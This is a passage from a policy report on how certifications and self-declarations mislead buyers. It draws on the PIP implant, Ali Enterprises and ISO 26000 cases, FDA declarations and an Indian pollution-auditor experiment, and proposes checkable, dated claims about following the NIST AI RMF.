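France's Cour de cassation found that TÜV's auditors had seen warning signs. They checked PIP's orders for raw materials, which showed that it was buying too little approved gel for the implants it made, and none at all in 2004. PIP must therefore have been filling some of the implants with something else. The auditors also found serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. They played these problems down, recommended keeping the certification, and grew steadily closer to PIP.

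According to the EU judgment, which took its facts from the German court, TÜV never inspected business records. The French findings are more damaging because they mean the auditors had the key evidence and did nothing about it.

TÜV Rheinland disputes its liability. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it says PIP systematically hid the other gel, and that its own role was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products". This describes the approval fairly, and it is why the CE mark was weaker evidence than patients assumed. But verifying procedures includes checking purchases against production, so this defense doesn't answer the finding about the orders.

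Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported the 2023 decisions as final confirmation that TÜV was liable. TÜV replies that the case went back to an appeal court in Lyon, whose rulings could face further appeals. Part of the remaining dispute is over when TÜV's liability began, and the date could decide which women receive compensation. The Paris court had held TÜV liable from September 2006, although the suspicious orders were older. In another case, according to a second ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023), an appeal court had held it liable from 2001, before the fraud began, while finding that auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004.

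The long dispute also delayed other women's claims. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), the commercial court in Toulon had two more cases against TÜV pending that February, and was waiting for a final decision on liability before ruling on many new requests for compensation.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

SA8000 is a voluntary standard for working conditions that covers nine areas, including child labour, wages, and health and safety. Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, owns the standard, and separate certifiers inspect factories against it. On 20 August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, which made jeans for export in Karachi. A subcontractor had carried out the audit.

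The factory caught fire 22 days later, on 11 September. More than 250 workers died, as Zaheer reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012). Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

The factory's main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, cited the certificate in its own defence. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK said it had placed its orders in "good faith" because an independent auditor had found fire-safety problems at the factory and checked it four times in all, until none remained. Repeat audits do little good, however, if the factory can prepare for each one. The owners' lawyer also presented the certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer.

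Aleem Ahmed, a former worker, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed by the day it burned. Both accounts could be partly true, because an auditor could have accurately recorded extinguishers that were later removed. Barred windows are harder to explain as a recent change. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) reports that the factory was also not legally registered, which an auditor could have discovered from official records.

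In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson doesn't explain why so many people were unable to get out. In 2019 a German court dismissed a claim by victims against KiK because they had brought it too late. In 2018 families and campaign groups complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. That office can mediate, but it can't rule that a certifier is legally liable.

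*Pakistan*, an article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the certificate itself did harm because it left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer. That probably overstates the effect of a three-week-old certificate. The argument applies better to KiK's earlier audits, the last of which was in December 2011, because a buyer that believes it has already dealt with fire safety is unlikely to send someone to check whether the doors open.

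### Scope, payment, access and checking

| | Grenfell panels | PIP implants | Ali Enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the scope? | A panel, described more broadly than the tests allowed | A quality system and an approved design | Working conditions at one factory |
| Who paid the assessor? | Arconic | PIP | Presumably the factory, as is usual |
| Did the assessor see the real product or site? | It relied on test reports that Arconic supplied | It visited the factory but did not inspect implants | Yes, though perhaps after the factory had prepared for the visit |
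| Could the reader check? | Partly; the colours and core were in the text, but the cassette test was hidden | Patients could not; the auditors could | KiK could have sent its own inspector without warning |

PIP's auditors played down what they found, perhaps partly because PIP was a paying client. But payment alone is a poor explanation for these failures, because companies pay for most certificates, including those for ISO 14001, which has a better record than many other voluntary schemes. The assessed companies also controlled much of what their assessors saw. Arconic chose the test reports, PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and Ali Enterprises may have known as well. EU rules later provided for unannounced audits of medical-device makers, but *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the certifiers' association TÜV-Verband, warns that a reform would largely abolish them.

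### How far the comparison with AI goes

The PIP case is the closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, since in both an auditor can approve a company's procedures without testing what it sells. Suppose a firm that sells hiring software is certified, then replaces the language model behind its ranking tool with a cheaper one and doesn't update its records. An auditor who reads only the policies will miss the change, but comparing the records with the firm's bills from model suppliers could reveal it, much as PIP's gel orders could have exposed the fraud.

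The Grenfell panels show why buyers need to know which version of a product the seller tested, and in what setting. A bias test of version 3 of a hiring tool, run on applications written in English, is weak evidence about how version 4 ranks applications in Spanish. Buyers have even more reason to ask about software, because it changes far more often than cladding.

A claim to follow the AI RMF differs from all three cases because no assessor checks it. Arconic had to hide a test result to get the certificate it wanted, and PIP had to deceive visiting auditors for years, but the careless hiring firm could claim alignment without hiding anything. Certification also leaves records, which let the Grenfell Tower Inquiry reconstruct who sent which test report to the BBA and when. A company that claims alignment on its trust page may have no records to support the claim.

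People harmed by an AI product also have fewer companies to sue. The claims against TÜV depended on duties that EU law gave it as a notified body, and NIST has no such duties when a company cites its framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines the company, but the standard is voluntary, so a court couldn't apply the TÜV rulings directly. The EU's AI Act is closer to the TÜV cases because it requires notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, but national law would probably still decide whether an injured person could claim against the assessor.

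There is also reason to expect people to rely less on AI frameworks than on CE marks. PIP could not legally sell its implants in the EU without a CE mark, but nobody needs to follow the AI RMF to sell software. A professional buyer may know this and give little weight to a vendor's claim to follow it.

AI buyers have another advantage, because they can often test the product themselves. An employer can try out a hiring tool before signing the contract, while a patient can't open an implant to examine the gel, and an architect can't easily set fire to a full-size wall. Job applicants, like patients, have to trust whatever checks other people made.

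## Which design features make a framework harder to misuse?

A framework is harder to misuse when claims about it include details that could turn out to be false, and when someone other than the supplier chooses who checks those claims. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, which changed several features at once. Features that are easier to add, such as a clause that forbids certification, have mostly changed the words companies use.

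### Clauses that forbid certification

ISO 26000 is a guide to social responsibility that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in November 2010. Like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), it contains no requirements. But it also warns that offering to certify an organisation to it, or claiming to be certified, "would be a misrepresentation of the intent and purpose" of the standard. ISO (2010) reinforced this in a joint statement with the International Accreditation Forum, whose members accredit certifiers. The forum resolved that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000 and asked certifiers to report misuse.

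Some firms sold certificates anyway. *Misconceptions and Misuse*, a log kept by one of the standard's drafters, records that the Hong Kong firm ACI issued one in August 2009, based on a committee draft. The certifier Swiss TS issued another in July 2010, also before the standard was published. ISO's secretary-general wrote to Swiss TS that November and got the certificate withdrawn, although a copy was still online more than a year later.

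The log lists 17 other cases that reached ISO between June 2011 and March 2013. Six concern certificates that companies had received or said they held. Most of the others concern loose wording, such as references to the standard's "requirements". In eight of the 17, ISO's advisers left the matter to a national standards body. Two companies changed their websites.

Nobody knows how common the practice was. Reuters Events' *Rogue certification of the new sustainabilty standards has become a challenge* reports that ISO would not say how many firms it had caught. A December 2011 bulletin reproduced in *Worth reading* mentions a dozen reports of possible violations and concludes that misuse was not widespread. But ISO 26000 has no register of users, so there is no way to work out what share of them made false claims.

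ISO also told organisations which words to use. The bulletin gives these examples.

| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Using or applying | Certified according to |
| Based on | Conformance with |
| Following the guidance | Compliance with |

ISO still offers guidance on wording for users of the standard. If NIST adopted the same guidance, a company could no longer make the false claim that its AI "complies with" the AI RMF. But it could still make the vague claim that it "follows" the framework, which is the word SolarWinds used about its security.

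Certifiers can get around ISO 26000's clause against certification by giving the document another name. After the Swiss TS case, Switzerland's accreditation service said it couldn't forbid ISO 26000 audits outside a certifier's accredited work, but it urged certifiers to issue a "confirmation" instead of a certificate. In 2013 an Armenian company received a document headed "Confirmation" from an Austrian firm, and the press reported it as an ISO 26000 certificate. Speeki, a compliance company, sells a "conformance assessment" aligned with ISO 26000.

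Another option is to write a standard similar to ISO 26000 that does contain requirements. Denmark, Portugal and Brazil did this, as did Austria with ONR 192500. When an Austrian gas network company obtained a certificate to ONR 192500, newspapers called the company the country's first to be certified to ISO 26000. Greene, in *USCIB's Adam Greene says that ISO's member organisations are creating further confusion*, complains that national bodies created these standards so that they could sell certifications. ISO couldn't stop them, because it has no authority over its members. Still, an auditor can check a company against ONR 192500, so a certificate that names it is less misleading than one that names ISO 26000.

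According to *ISO 20400 certification The facts* (2023), any independent firm may give an opinion that refers to ISO 20400, a guide to sustainable purchasing, as long as the firm discloses its criteria and doesn't call the result certification. NIST could adopt the same rule for opinions like the one Coalfire gave Workday. This would cost very little, and NIST is already revising the AI RMF. But the ISO 26000 cases suggest that someone also has to look for violations and send letters about them.

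### What a supplier's declaration must contain

A supplier that vouches for its own product can follow ISO/IEC 17050-1, an international standard that requires the supplier's declaration to identify the supplier, the product or process, the requirements it meets, the date, the person who signed and any limits on the declaration's validity. The supplier must base the declaration on a test, audit or other assessment, and is responsible for withdrawing it when necessary. The standard recommends that one person review the results and another sign. It also rejects the term "self-certification", to avoid confusion with the work of certification bodies.

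A careless hiring firm could still fill in a declaration form with its name, the version of its ranking tool and the date, and write "AI RMF 1.0" under "requirements". The form would look complete even though the framework has no requirements to meet. A declaration is only useful if it names a requirement the product could fail, such as a maximum gap between how the tool ranks men and women.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses these declarations in its reviews of medical devices. Under the FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), a manufacturer can declare that a device conforms to a published standard and then submit less supporting data. In return, it has to accept several conditions:

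- The FDA must have recognised that version of the standard.
- The device must meet every requirement, with no deviations.
- The manufacturer must finish the testing before it applies.
- It must keep the data and hand them over if the FDA asks.

Falsifying a declaration is illegal. A manufacturer that meets only part of a standard can still cite it, but can't file a declaration. In its slides for manufacturers, the FDA adds that a declaration should give the agency's recognition number for each standard, which makes the version easy to look up.

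The FDA reports that some manufacturers still cite versions of standards it doesn't recognise, or standards that don't apply to their device. An FDA reviewer can catch these mistakes and ask for more information, whereas nobody at NIST has to approve a vendor's trust page. The FDA also warns that meeting a standard usually satisfies only part of what an application needs to show. It says declarations typically reduce paperwork, but gives no figures on whether they make devices safer.

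### Logos and trademarks

A logo has no room for a scope or a date, so certifiers have rules about where their clients can put one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars their marks from product packaging, as European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* explains. Shoppers might otherwise think that someone had tested the product. Packaging can carry a written statement, but the certifier must have rules for such statements. European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* quotes a further rule that there must be "no ambiguity" about what was certified or by whom.

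Software usually has no packaging, so the equivalent mistake is to put an ISO/IEC 42001 logo on the login page of a hiring tool. A certifier that applied the rule on ambiguity strictly would tell its client to move the logo or add a sentence about what the certificate covers. A separate standard (ISO/IEC, 2021) covers the protection and control of third-party marks, including QR codes. A QR code that opened the certifier's own record, rather than the supplier's website, would let a buyer check the certificate's scope in seconds without relying on the supplier's word.

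Trademark law lets the owner of a mark stop companies from using it if they haven't earned it. Manufacturers can display the US government's ENERGY STAR label only on products that meet strict limits on energy use. *Market Development* (2024), by the Commerce Department's NTIA, suggests ENERGY STAR as a model for certifying AI and credits it with wide adoption and large energy savings. But ENERGY STAR relies on a measured quantity, and there is no similar measure of how trustworthy an AI system is. Trademarking a logo also does little to stop a company from writing "NIST-aligned" in plain text.

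### Registers, and claims that cost careless firms more

Public registers make false claims easier to catch, as one did in the Privacy Shield cases. Registers of certificates can also show each certificate's scope and expiry date, which suppliers tend to leave out of their marketing. But registers don't stop a company from getting a genuine certificate with a narrow scope and relying on customers not to look it up.

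There is also an economic argument for evidence that is harder to produce. Suppose a reputation for responsible AI would bring a hiring-software company $50,000 in extra profit. Writing "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" costs any company about $1,000, so careful and careless firms both do it and buyers learn nothing. Publishing good results from an outside bias test costs the careful firm $20,000 but would cost the careless firm $80,000, because the careless firm would have to fix its tool first. Only the careful firm gains by publishing, so buyers can use the results to distinguish between the two.

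Economists call it a pooling equilibrium when good and poor performers make the same claim, and a separating equilibrium when only good performers make it. *Signalling Responsibility* (2018) argues that ISO 26000 produces pooling, because claiming to follow it takes little money or effort and nobody verifies the claim. The Dutch standards body set up a website where companies can pay to publish declarations about their use of ISO 26000, but the article argues that the fee and effort are probably too small to deter poor performers. The argument is theoretical, and the article has no data on how those companies behaved.

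Sweden has added an outside check to such declarations. A small or medium-sized organisation can describe its sustainability work in a form based on ISO 26000 and pay an accredited body to verify it. RISE's *Verification of Sustainability Declaration SIS/TS2* and SBSC both advertise this service, and SBSC says its audit confirms that the declaration's content is correct. This suits guidance, which contains no requirements, because the verifier checks what the organisation said it did. Both web pages nevertheless invite customers to make contact about "certification". The word may be left over from a standard page design, but its presence shows how easily verification of a declaration can be labelled certification.

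### Tests that a computer can run

Companies often assemble compliance documents long after the work they describe. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating the evidence while a model is being trained. It builds on OSCAL, a format NIST developed for recording security controls and the results of checking them. It adds 16 AI fields, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for that threshold and what happens if the model fails. The software runs each test, records the result and can halt training after a failure.

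The trial used a credit-scoring model and a public set of 1,000 German loan records. Each ratio in the table compares two groups' rates of a given outcome, and 1 means the rates are equal.

| Check | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad loans | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between men and women, in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups, in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
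| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men and women, in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

These results give a reader specifics to question, which the statement "we evaluated bias" does not. For example, the threshold for age is much looser than the one for sex, and the data still failed it. The paper also reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Their ratio is 0.787, which would fail the 0.80 threshold, but the table gives 0.818 and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The two figures may measure different things, but a buyer would know to ask why they differ.

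The format can't ensure good judgement. A company could choose easy thresholds or unrepresentative data, and the software would still record a pass. The sample policy justifies 0.80 by citing an American employment guideline from 1978, which might not convince a European bank's customers. The format can also contain mistakes. The paper links human oversight to Govern 6.3 of the AI RMF, which doesn't exist, because Govern 6 has only two subcategories.

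Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also tested a medical-imaging system, but not a language model. The lead author founded the company that maintains the software. The trials show that the software can produce the files, but they didn't involve buyers or regulators, so it is unknown whether it would make false claims less common.

### Levels of assurance and expiry

"Independently audited" can describe a week of reading policies or months of testing inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit of an advanced AI developer could have found. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the top level, they have enough access to rule out significant deception by the company.

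| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Recommended soon for the leading developers; more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible |

If the six companies in the White House Accord had to state a level, customers could tell a light audit from a thorough one. But someone who sees "AAL-1" on a website might assume 1 is the highest of the four levels, when it is the lowest. A company could also leave the level out unless a contract or law required the company to state it.

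Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. They warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". A fixed expiry date is easier for a buyer to check, but a company with a three-year certificate could replace its model the day after the audit and keep the certificate for the full term. It makes sense to use both an expiry date and a list of changes that end the finding early. Someone would still have to notice the changes, and the company usually knows about them first.

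The levels are a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that they improve audits. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from more demand for audits, but they also have direct experience of how much access companies allow.

### Auditors the company didn't choose

The evidence is much stronger on who should pick the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

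These safeguards were mostly not followed in practice. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
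- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factories.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees an audit.

The engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

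Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

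The experiment introduced the parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have failed if the fee didn't cover the work, and with a higher fee alone, auditors might have kept the extra money without auditing more carefully. Some separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. An honest report could also have serious consequences, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories in the year before the study.

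Buyers of AI could copy much of this. A group of towns could charge every seller of hiring software the same fee, assign each one an assessor at random, and have a second assessor repeat one test in five. The second assessor could use an ordinary customer account so the seller couldn't tell the test from normal use. Repeating a test on software should be cheaper than sending engineers back to a factory, provided both assessors get the same version.

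The towns would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Gujarat's auditors measured particles against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the AI RMF has no such limits, so two honest assessors using Measure 2.11, on bias, could choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions.

### Penalties and defences

Penalties deter specific false claims better than vague ones, as the FTC and False Claims Act cases suggest. Heavier penalties for vague claims would add little deterrence and could make companies say less.

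A legal defence should likewise depend on specific facts about what a company tested and fixed. The broad reading of the Texas law would instead reward substantial compliance with guidance. NTIA suggests that legislators could tie protection from liability to certification, which would be reasonable if a product could fail the certification test. If any certificate automatically provided a defence, sellers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

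### Two AI frameworks compared

The table compares the AI RMF with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Feature | NIST AI RMF | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against overclaiming | Says it is voluntary and not a checklist, but doesn't call claims of compliance a misuse | The code itself says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act |
| Rules for claims | None | Companies sign a form and choose chapters |
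| Public register | None | A list of signatories |
| Expiry | Version numbers, but no expiry for claims | Companies must decide again when the code changes |
| Testable requirements | None | Some, but companies write much of their own safety framework |
| Penalty | None from NIST | Fines if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| Checker the company didn't choose | None | The Commission's AI Office |

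The EU code does better on every row, mainly because a law and a regulator back it. The NIST AI RMF has neither, and NIST would have to create a certification scheme to add most of the missing features. Even without one, NIST could add a warning, a list of permitted phrases, and a short template for claims with spaces for the product, version, date, test and result.

### A claim that a buyer could check

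The careful hiring firm might first write, "Our AI complies with the NIST AI RMF." With such a template, it could instead write the statement below, which uses invented details.

> We used NIST's AI RMF 1.0 as guidance when we tested version 3 of our applicant-ranking tool. NIST has not reviewed the tool. This statement does not cover our other products. In May 2026 we paid Example Assessors, which did not help build the tool, to run it on 6,000 realistic applications in English. For Measure 2.11, they compared how often equally qualified applicants reached the top fifth of the ranking. The lower group's rate divided by the higher group's was 0.93 for sex, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for disability. Before the test, we had decided not to release the tool if any ratio was below 0.85. An earlier build scored 0.71 for age, so we delayed the release and fixed it. We did not test for differences by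 race, and we did not test applications in other languages. This statement expires on 31 May 2027, or as soon as we change the ranking model. Customers can ask us for the full report and the test applications. Our head of product safety signed this statement.

A buyer could call the assessors, check the version number and run the same applications through the tool. An employer with many Spanish-speaking applicants would see that the test didn't cover them. The careless firm would have to invent an assessor and results to copy the statement, and investigators could prove that fabrication far more easily than they could prove that a firm wasn't "aligned".

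The statement still has weak points. The firm chose the assessor and the threshold, and a buyer might think 0.85 is too low. Equal rankings also don't show that the tool finds good employees. The references to NIST add almost nothing, because the useful information is in the test.

### What stricter rules would cost

Strict rules could reduce the number of companies that use a framework. ISO made ISO 26000 a guide partly because industry representatives worried about the cost of certification, according to Reuters Events. The guide sold roughly 10,000 copies in its first year, and at least 40 countries adopted it as a national standard. Compulsory audits might have limited it to far fewer organisations. But rules about what companies can claim don't stop anyone from using the guidance. They mainly discourage companies that wanted something to advertise, and losing some of those would make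 the remaining claims more informative.

Companies might also become less candid. A firm that must publish every poor result has a reason to run fewer tests, much as critics feared in the SolarWinds case. The FDA's system avoids part of this problem because manufacturers keep the test data and normally submit only the declaration. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that the public could see a summary while the board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report. Some secrecy is acceptable if it encourages honest testing, as long as someone outside the company can read the details.

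Precise requirements go out of date, especially in AI. A bias test designed for software that sorts CVs may be useless for an AI agent that interviews applicants. NIST kept the AI RMF general partly so that it could cover many kinds of system, and filling it with thresholds would be a mistake. The thresholds could go in separate test standards, which could change more often. The FDA handles changes to standards by recognising particular versions and allowing transition periods between them.

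Outside tests would be hardest for small firms to afford. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers had to raise the money to pay auditors nearly twice the usual price. A permanent scheme could base fees on company size, or require outside tests only for products that could do serious harm. The seller of a low-risk tool could make an honest claim at no cost: "We used AI RMF 1.0 as a source of questions when we reviewed this product in May 2026. Nobody outside the company has checked our answers."
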